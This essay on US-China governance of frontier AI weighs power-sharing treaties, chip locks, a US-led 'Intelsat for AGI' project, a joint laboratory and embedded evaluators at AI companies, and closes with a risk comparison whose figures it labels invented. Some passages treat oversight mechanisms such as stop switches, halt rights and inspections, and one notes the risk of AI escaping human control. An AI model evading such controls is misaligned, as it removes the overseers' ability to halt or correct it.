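Mutual vetoes are one way to provide what Aarne and Petrie call a balance-of-power guarantee, an assurance that no major state will get too far ahead of the others in AI. States could also cap the size of training runs, cap each country's total compute, share access to the leading models, or move all frontier work into one international project.

A cap on training runs would not stop researchers from finding better methods, and a state with more compute could use more AI systems to look for them. A cap on what the models can do would be more direct, but it would need tests that a determined state couldn't cheat.

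A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader. It can get as far ahead as it likes but promises not to threaten other states' security. It might agree not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union made a promise of this kind in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice.

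Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could cover some foreseeable dangerous technologies. Unforeseen ones are a much bigger problem, because inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research effort to find them. Offensive weapons are also hard to define. A drone that shoots down missiles over its own territory is clearly defensive, but one that destroys launchers in enemy territory might be offensive or defensive.

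A leader would greatly prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee rather than a balance-of-power guarantee, since it could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. The rival has good reason to insist on more, because by the time somebody invents a weapon that the treaty doesn't mention, the rival may be too far behind to demand a new clause. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that lagging states may push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

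### Evidence from civil wars

Nobody has tried sharing control of frontier AI with a rival, but many governments have shared power with rebels. The rebels' position is similar in that they give up their weapons in return for a place in the political system, and then have to worry that the government will turn on them. In *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence*, Yılmaz (2007) counted 144 civil wars that had ended since 1945, 77 of which had started again by the end of 2004.

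Early studies were encouraging. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that the more kinds of power the two sides agreed to share (political, territorial, military or economic), the more likely peace was to last. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, looked at 16 agreements that shared or divided military power, and found better prospects for peace where the parties fully carried out those terms. But parties that already wanted peace were probably also more willing to carry them out.

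Mattes and Savun (2009), in *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, studied two kinds of terms in 46 settlements. Some reduce fear, such as a guaranteed place in government, and others make it harder to resume fighting, such as keeping the armies apart. They found that the second kind helped peace last, and that political power-sharing was the most promising way to reduce fear.

Later work casts doubt on whether a place in government is what prevents civil war. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, used a global data set to compare three kinds of power sharing. Inclusive arrangements bring rival groups into central government, dispersive ones divide power among regions or groups, and constraining ones limit what any ruler can do, for example through civil liberties and independent courts. Only the constraining kind made civil war less likely. Gates and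 colleagues argue that the other two mainly serve political elites, whereas courts and civil liberties protect ordinary people, who then have less reason to rebel.

Roeder and Rothchild argue in *Sustainable Peace* that power-sharing may be the only compromise that ends the fighting, but that it can also make a durable peace harder to build. It lets each group's leaders block the government and demand more, which leads to deadlock. They prefer to divide power among separate institutions and leave some decisions to private citizens. USIP's *Negotiations Continued* (2019) also warns that power-sharing can freeze an unstable situation, and recommends forums where the parties can settle new disputes as they arise.

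Yılmaz tested two features that power-sharing constitutions often combine, and found that regional self-government helped peace to last while veto rights worked against it. This counts against the hope that vetoes would stabilise a deal over AI.

The largest estimates come from Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*. Johnson covered 124 settlements between 1975 and 2015, and treated each pairing of a government with a rebel group separately, which gave 168 pairs. In 72 of them, or 43%, the fighting stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. For an otherwise average conflict, the statistical model gave these chances of success:

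| Political power-sharing in the settlement | Predicted chance that the fighting ends |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A coalition that lasts only through the transition | 22% |
| Permanent constitutional guarantees | 94% |

Johnson attributes the difference to the rebels' expectations. A government usually has the advantage in the first election after a war, and it keeps its army while the rebels disarm. If the rebels' share of power ends with that election, those who expect to lose are better off returning to war while they still can. In Angola in 1992, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi resumed fighting after a poor result in the first round of the presidential election.

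Johnson also found that settlements worked better if they gave rebels senior posts in the army or defence ministry, whereas merging ordinary rebel soldiers into the army made no clear difference. By analogy, including the rival's officials in the leader's decision-making might do more for stability than giving jobs to the rival's engineers, and it would spread less know-how.

### Why the estimates disagree

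Selection distorts these comparisons, as it does comparisons of nuclear aid. Suppose hard conflicts have an 80% chance of restarting and easy ones have a 40% chance, and that power-sharing cuts either risk by a quarter. If only the hard conflicts get power-sharing, 60% of them restart, compared with 40% of the easy ones, so power-sharing looks harmful even though it would lower the risk in both.

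The bias can also run the other way. Johnson counts Angola's 2002 agreement as a success for permanent guarantees, but government troops had killed Savimbi only weeks earlier and his movement was close to defeat. The results hold when Johnson controls for the two sides' relative strength, though a broad measure could miss such a sudden collapse. Only about 22 of the 124 settlements contained permanent guarantees, so a few cases like Angola could change the results substantially.

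Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, tried to correct for selection by adjusting for how much violence each country was likely to face when the parties signed. Across 440 power-sharing agreements between 1989 and 2020, violence became 8% less frequent and 18% less intense. For comprehensive agreements, which tried to settle the whole conflict, the reductions were 10% and 30%. Almost 90% of the power-sharing agreements did not stop the violence completely. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, also modelled the choice to share power and found that sharing it reduced conflict.

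Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, doubts that any study comparing countries has isolated the effect of power-sharing. Researchers don't agree on how to define it, and their counts of cases since the Second World War range from 9 to 53. Sambanis also reran a prominent study of power-sharing and the survival of democracy using a different record of when wars began and ended, and that change alone greatly altered the results.

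### How far the findings apply to AI

Johnson's point about expiry dates applies most easily to AI because it depends on the commitment problem, which isn't specific to civil wars. If a rival's say lapses when the leader pulls ahead, the rival has a reason to break the deal shortly before then.

The finding on constraints seems to favour firm limits on what the leading country may do with its AI over a seat for its rival on a joint committee. This finding is harder to apply, because courts can restrain a government only if it obeys them, and no court could make the United States or China obey.

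Outside enforcement is another difference. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that groups in civil wars between 1940 and 1990 almost always fought to the finish unless an outside power guaranteed an agreement. No outside power is strong enough to guarantee an agreement between the United States and China. However, a rival state would give up much less than rebels do. It could close its frontier AI programme and keep its army and nuclear weapons, which would protect it until AI made them obsolete. In the same period, 55% of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars.

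AI deals may also have to work on a different timescale. The long-term problems that worry Roeder and Rothchild would matter less in an agreement meant to last three years, but a veto that delays an urgent safety decision could do harm within hours. Johnson's test of success is five years of peace, which may be longer than an AI agreement needs to last or realistically could.

None of these studies compares a share of power with a cash payment, which is the choice facing the leader. In the earlier example, where a payout had a 50% chance of holding, sharing control was safer only if that deal had more than a 67% chance of holding, or more than 80% if its collapse would make the race more dangerous. Johnson's figures suggest that permanent guarantees might produce a gain that large, and that temporary ones might make matters worse. Mueller and Rauh's smaller effects are a reason for more caution,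 though they measure violence rather than whether agreements survive.

### When the leader no longer needs consent

A leader with a decisive advantage could ignore the rival's veto. Forethought considers it plausible that the first project to build superintelligence could quickly raise its own army, disarm every other country without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would then choose whether to give any power back. The United States had a far smaller advantage when it ended the atomic veto held by Britain, its ally, in 1948.

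Civil-war research also shows that a group can have rights on paper without sharing power in practice. Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots a large share of power, and because it is technically still in force, a leading data set lists Cyprus among the best examples of inclusive power-sharing. But as Sambanis points out, the island has been divided since 1974, and the Turkish Cypriot north has no part in that government. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, found that formal rules affect ethnic conflict mostly by leading groups to share power in practice. A veto that the leader did not respect would therefore do little for stability.

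Giving a rival a real say could even make things worse if that say later lost its value. Sambanis reports that groups are more likely to come into conflict with the state after losing self-government they once had. A rival that saw its veto becoming worthless would have the same reason to attack early as one that had never had a veto, and it might also feel cheated.

The objection is right about vetoes that exist only on paper. One reply is to give the veto physical force, so that the leader's chips stop working without the rival's permission. However capable the leader's AI became, it would still need chips to run on. Aarne and Petrie's work suggests that such a veto would require at least the following:

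- Both sides have to trust the lock. They could design it together, or each could supply its own security processor for every chip, which would shut down if the two processors disagreed. Duplicating the parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%.
- Inspectors from both sides have to watch the factories, test finished chips and keep track of where they go.
- The licences have to expire quickly enough for a refusal to matter.
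- The leader must not be able to replace the locked chips in secret. No country can yet make frontier chips entirely on its own, and states could deliberately keep it that way.

Chips that already exist are a serious difficulty. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year and every new chip has a lock from today. After three years, seven-eighths of the total would have locks, but the remaining eighth would equal all the compute in the world today. It could train models at least as capable as the current ones, and probably better ones as methods improve. The parties would have to destroy the old chips, fit them with locks or keep them under inspection.

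A lock might also fail when the rival needs it most. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single software flaw could let a state unlock a very large number of chips at once, and a leader with the world's best AI would be well placed to find such a flaw. The rival's veto could stop the chips, but it would not undo what the AI had already produced, such as the design for a weapon the leader had since built. The rival would therefore need to know roughly what the leader was using its AI for.

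Locked chips would have to be in place before the leader gained a decisive advantage, and the rival would have to demand them while it still had leverage. Forethought notes that other countries might be able to threaten war or cut off essential parts for chip-making. These threats would be weaker against a coalition that controlled the whole supply chain.

The rival also has to decide when to close its own programme. If installing the locks takes three years and the rival expects to lose its other leverage in two, closing the programme on the day of signing would leave it unprotected for a year. Keeping the programme going until most of the leader's compute had locks would be safer for the rival, but the race would continue in the meantime.

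## Arrangements that give a say without giving away the technology

A deal that let a rival stop the leader's AI, but not run or copy it, might provide much of the stability of shared control with little of the proliferation. The arrangements below are an international project led by the United States, a laboratory that the United States and China would own jointly, and outside examiners who work inside AI companies.

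| Arrangement | Who can stop the AI | Who can start a training run | Who holds the weights | What China receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project | Nine founding governments | The United States, within an agreed safety policy | The founders, in encrypted pieces | A share of profits and limited use of the AI, if it gives up frontier training |
| Joint laboratory | Unspecified | Unspecified | Probably both countries | Its own version of the model and about half the compute for running it |
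| Outside examiners | The company | The company | The company | Nothing at present |

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill calls the US-led project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation in which the United States held most of the votes but needed some allies for important decisions. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project.

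Five of the nine founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. So is Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China likelier to take part. Ownership would be divided like this:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
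- 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population;
- 23% for other governments, companies and individuals to buy in stages.

Votes would follow ownership, except that companies and individuals would have no vote. The United States could therefore settle most matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include choosing the developer, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

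The nine founders together hold 67%, just over two-thirds, so they can outvote everyone else when they all agree. Major decisions also need the approval of six founders, so any four can block one. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out this six-founder condition. Without it the allies would be much weaker, because the United States could get the extra votes it needed from outside shareholders even if all eight allies objected.

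Selling shares to companies could have a similar effect. MacAskill intends the United States to have 52% of the votes, but its share would be larger if the treaty counted only voting shares. If companies bought all 23 points on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. That would be enough for a two-thirds majority by itself, though the six-founder condition would still constrain it.

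Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. Two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a general safety policy, but within that policy the United States could begin a run whenever it liked. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives the allies influence over only a few decisions to make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

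Stopping the AI is easier. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to stop switches. MacAskill wants the switches mainly in case the United States tries to seize the project after building AGI, but they would also work in a safety emergency. If any one of the nine founders could stop the AI, and each made mistakes as often as the parties in the earlier five-party example, they would almost never miss a needed halt. But they would stop the AI in 37% of cases where no halt was needed. Requiring two founders to agree would reduce that to 7%, and they would still almost never miss a needed halt.

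MacAskill doesn't say how the project would restart after a halt. If a simple majority is enough, the United States could restart it immediately, and a worried ally could then halt it again. A workable treaty would need to specify how long a halt lasts and what evidence is needed to end it.

Each founder would also hold a piece of the encrypted weights, and any six could decrypt them. MacAskill intends this as another safeguard against an American seizure, although it protects stored weights much better than a model already in use. But it would also let any six of the eight allies combine their pieces without the United States and run the model in the data centres outside American territory. The United States would probably insist that every decryption include its own piece, which would give it a veto over using the weights.

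### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than one run by the United States alone. It might fall behind its competitors, or make a mistake that lets AI escape human control. Involving more governments would also make the project's secrets harder to keep. He tentatively thinks the plan is feasible and desirable, but one of his hesitations is the danger of concentrating so much power in one project.

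Limiting shared decisions to a narrow list partly addresses the worry about bureaucracy, but the list includes deployment, which can be urgent. If withdrawing a dangerous model counted as a deployment decision, four founders could keep it in use by blocking the required two-thirds vote. A stop switch would bypass their veto, but perhaps only by shutting down a whole data centre, including the models that hospitals rely on. The treaty should therefore let the project withdraw a model without that vote.

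Forethought has replied to the objection that a project with many members could hardly stop its technology from spreading. Intelsat shared all its technical information, but an AI project could share much less, admit few members and require strict security from contractors and governments. Membership would also give countries less reason to build frontier models of their own and perhaps publish the weights. This is a good answer for weights but a weaker one for know-how, which local engineers would pick up at each country's data centres.

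MacAskill would also make the project's training runs larger, perhaps by three or ten times. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts because a project far ahead of everyone else could pause for months at a critical moment without being overtaken. But a country outside the project would see that lead as the decisive advantage it fears.

### What China would be offered

China is not a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. He proposes inviting it to buy shares and join later. If it bought all 23% on offer, it would have roughly 24% of the votes, counting its portion of the shares reserved for countries in good standing. It would need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision alone. It would have no stop switch and no piece of the weights.

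If China stayed outside, it could still be in good standing. It would have to show that it had not trained any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without permission, which is roughly nine or ten months' work for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would also have to refrain from cyberattacks on members. In return it would receive:

- a share of the project's profits;
- use of some models through an interface;
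- the right to trade in AI products;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a fair share of newly valuable resources.

The main rival, China, therefore gets mostly a payout, along with access that the project can cut off. Its share of the profits looks small. China has about a sixth of the world's population, so it would own about 0.9% of the project if every country were in good standing, while the rival in the opening example wouldn't drop out for less than 18% of the prize. Buying more shares would hardly close the gap, since China would pay for them. The offer depends much more on the value of AI trade and on whether China believes the promise about its sovereignty than on these profits.

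China also has little protection against losing these benefits. Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, so the founders could cut China off after it had closed its frontier programme. If China keeps its standing until six founders vote to remove it, any four can block the removal. A payout that four American allies can defend is more believable than a promise from Washington alone. But if six founders must renew China's standing every year, four could end it by withholding their votes.

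The treaty is also temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. China would have little left to bargain with by then, and it would know this when it signed the temporary treaty.

This plan gives the most control to American allies, which are unlikely to race or to attack American data centres, and the least to China, the country most able to do either. MacAskill acknowledges that China is less likely to join such a project than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He prefers the coalition because it is more feasible and concedes less to authoritarian governments. The stop switches could still reassure China a little, since they make it harder for an American president to use the AI without allied consent. But the allies' interests differ from China's, and several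 allies might side with the United States in a war over Taiwan.

### A laboratory owned by both countries

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, would give China much more. They first reject disarmament, because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines and inventions the AI might have produced, whereas money saved on missiles can go to schools or hospitals. But the leading country can copy a model for its rival at almost no cost, which they argue would end the race immediately.

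The leader could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose solving this problem by merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory, giving it the best researchers and the most compute in the world. As long as it stayed ahead, each country would know that the other had nothing better.

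The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. Otherwise, equal access to the model would mean little, because a country with 10,000 times less compute could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

This arrangement needs less trust than a payout, because each country already has what it was promised. If the partnership broke up, both would keep the current model and what their engineers had learned, so neither would be helpless. Chinese developers are only months behind, so the laboratory would also spread less capability than it would with a rival that was far behind.

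Goldstein and Salib regard the exchange of ideas between the two countries' researchers as an advantage, and it may be one as far as those two countries are concerned. But a criminal group or a third government could attack whichever country had weaker security. Each country would also adapt its own version of the model, and one might remove safeguards that the other considered essential. Tests of the base model could not show whether either version was still safe.

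Even if the joint laboratory were the best in the world, a country could still work in secret. A secret national team could start from each new base model and improve it in one dangerous respect, such as its ability to do AI research. That would take far less compute than the original training, and engineers from the joint laboratory would know how to do it. To detect this, inspectors would have to account for how each country used its half of the inference compute, which would be intrusive.

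Goldstein and Salib argue that a joint laboratory could handle the danger of rogue AI more responsibly than two competitors, but they don't propose a voting rule or a right to halt training. With two equal owners, both would presumably have to agree to start a training run, but either should be able to stop one alone. The laboratory would need to give each country that right from its first day.

### Examiners who can look but not stop

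AI companies have recently let some outsiders see much more of their work without giving them any power over it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. Anthropic compares the six to examiners who work inside banks, but unlike a bank regulator, METR cannot order the company to change what it does.

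Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions. The same method could work between governments. Examiners could tell China whether an American company was keeping to a deal without revealing how the company trains its models.

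It is less clear how far China would believe them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". China has such developers, so it would get the conclusions but have to take the redacted evidence on trust.

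OpenAI announced a more limited programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, and safety researchers say the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One researcher complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

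A rival would want to change some of the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the assessor's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, the ones a rival would most want to know about. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A deal between governments could send them to a small joint committee instead, so that the rival could learn about internal models without the results being made public.

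Apollo Research negotiated a right that would be particularly useful in such a deal. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its four months' work. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). A rival government could treat a run of refusals as a warning, even if it never learned what they concerned.

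Examiners who own part of a company have a reason to go easy on it, and Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A rival that had taken its payout in shares would not meet that standard. It could instead nominate independent experts from a third country, which would also reduce the risk of sending the leader a spy like Klaus Fuchs. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. Examiners could run such tests on the leader's own machines without taking away a copy of the weights.

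None of this lets a rival prevent anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that examiners may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A quarterly report is useful to a rival that has closed its own programme only if the rival can act on it.

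### Joining inspection to a halt right

A rule requiring the project to halt after certain findings by examiners would give the rival a say without giving it the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed a suitable model, though for a project run by the US government alone. Either technical staff or the leadership could order an emergency pause. New training would need approval from a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

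With a rival included, such a package might work like this:

1. The leader keeps the weights. Examiners whom both governments accept work on its premises and report to both.
2. Either government can halt a training run for three days without giving proof. The halt continues after that only if the examiners find a serious danger.
3. A run above an agreed size needs both governments' consent. If the rival objects, the examiners decide within 30 days whether its objection is about safety or a breach of the deal.
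4. The rival stops its own frontier training, accepts similar inspections, and receives money as well.

The examiners have the casting vote because two governments can't break a tie between themselves. The leader would also want a limit on halts called without proof. If each government could call four a year, a hostile rival could hold up the leader for at most 12 days a year. Patching or withdrawing a model would not need anyone's consent.

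The halt would take effect before any diplomacy, so slow officials could not delay it, but they would still need to hear about it quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a US system for urgent intelligence warnings set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If the alert reached them that fast, three days would give two governments time to consult their experts.

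The examiners are the package's obvious weak point. Each side will suspect them of favouring the other, and a small group with this much influence would be a target for bribery and spying. They also learn something about how the leader's models work, even if they take no files away.

### A comparison with invented figures

The next table compares this package with a payout and with full sharing. All the figures are invented. They give the percentage chance of a disaster from each cause while the deal is supposed to be in force.

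| Package | Race, sabotage or defection | Delay | Leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout only | 12 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Limited veto and halt right, without weights | 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Shared weights, with unanimity on everything | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 |

A payout still carries some risk of delay, because a company's own shutdown can fail, and some risk of leaks, because thieves can steal the leader's weights. The limited package raises both risks a little. Full sharing calms the rival most, but it puts the weights in more places and lets either side block an urgent fix. Adding the risks together slightly overstates the totals, because two disasters could happen together. If the causes are independent, the totals are 14.6, 10.7 and 16.1, and the ranking does not change.

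The payout carries less risk from delay and leaks, but on these figures that is not enough to make it the better option. Even with no risk from either, its total would be 12, which is worse than 11. It is better only if the rival trusts it enough to bring the 12 below 8.

To see how much trust that takes, suppose that race, sabotage or defection has a 4% chance of causing disaster if a deal holds and a 20% chance if it fails. The payout's figure of 12 then corresponds to a 50% chance of holding, and the limited package's figure of 7 to a chance of about 81%. The payout's figure falls below 8 if its chance of holding is above 75%.

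More generally, call these chances p for the payout and v for the limited package. A failed deal adds 16 percentage points of risk, and the limited package adds 1 point from delay and leaks. The payout is safer when

16 × (v − p) < 1,

that is, when the limited package is less than 6.25 percentage points likelier to hold. A rival that already trusts the leader might well fall within that margin. One that expects the leader to stop paying as soon as it can probably would not.

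The choice also depends on how much risk a failed deal adds. If the rival has a 50% chance of accepting the payout and an 81% chance of accepting the limited package, the package is safer when failure adds more than about 3.2 points of risk. Someone who thinks racing is only slightly more dangerous than a deal should therefore prefer the payout, even if the rival is quite likely to reject it.

The estimates for delay and leaks would have to be badly wrong to change the order of the top two. The limited package's risk from delay would have to rise from 1.5 to more than 5.5, which might happen if the leader often needed to train a new model quickly to defend against an attack. Its risk from leaks would have to rise from 2.5 to more than 6.5, perhaps because one of the examiners was a spy.

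Sharing weights, by contrast, does badly because of delay and leaks. Those two risks would add up to 12 even if sharing removed all danger of racing, sabotage and defection. Replacing unanimity with the limited package's rules would cut the delay risk to 1.5 and the total risk to 14.5, slightly better than the payout. Sharing weights would beat the limited package as well only if the leak risk also fell from 8 to below 4.5. Sealed chips might achieve that if they proved hard enough to break open.
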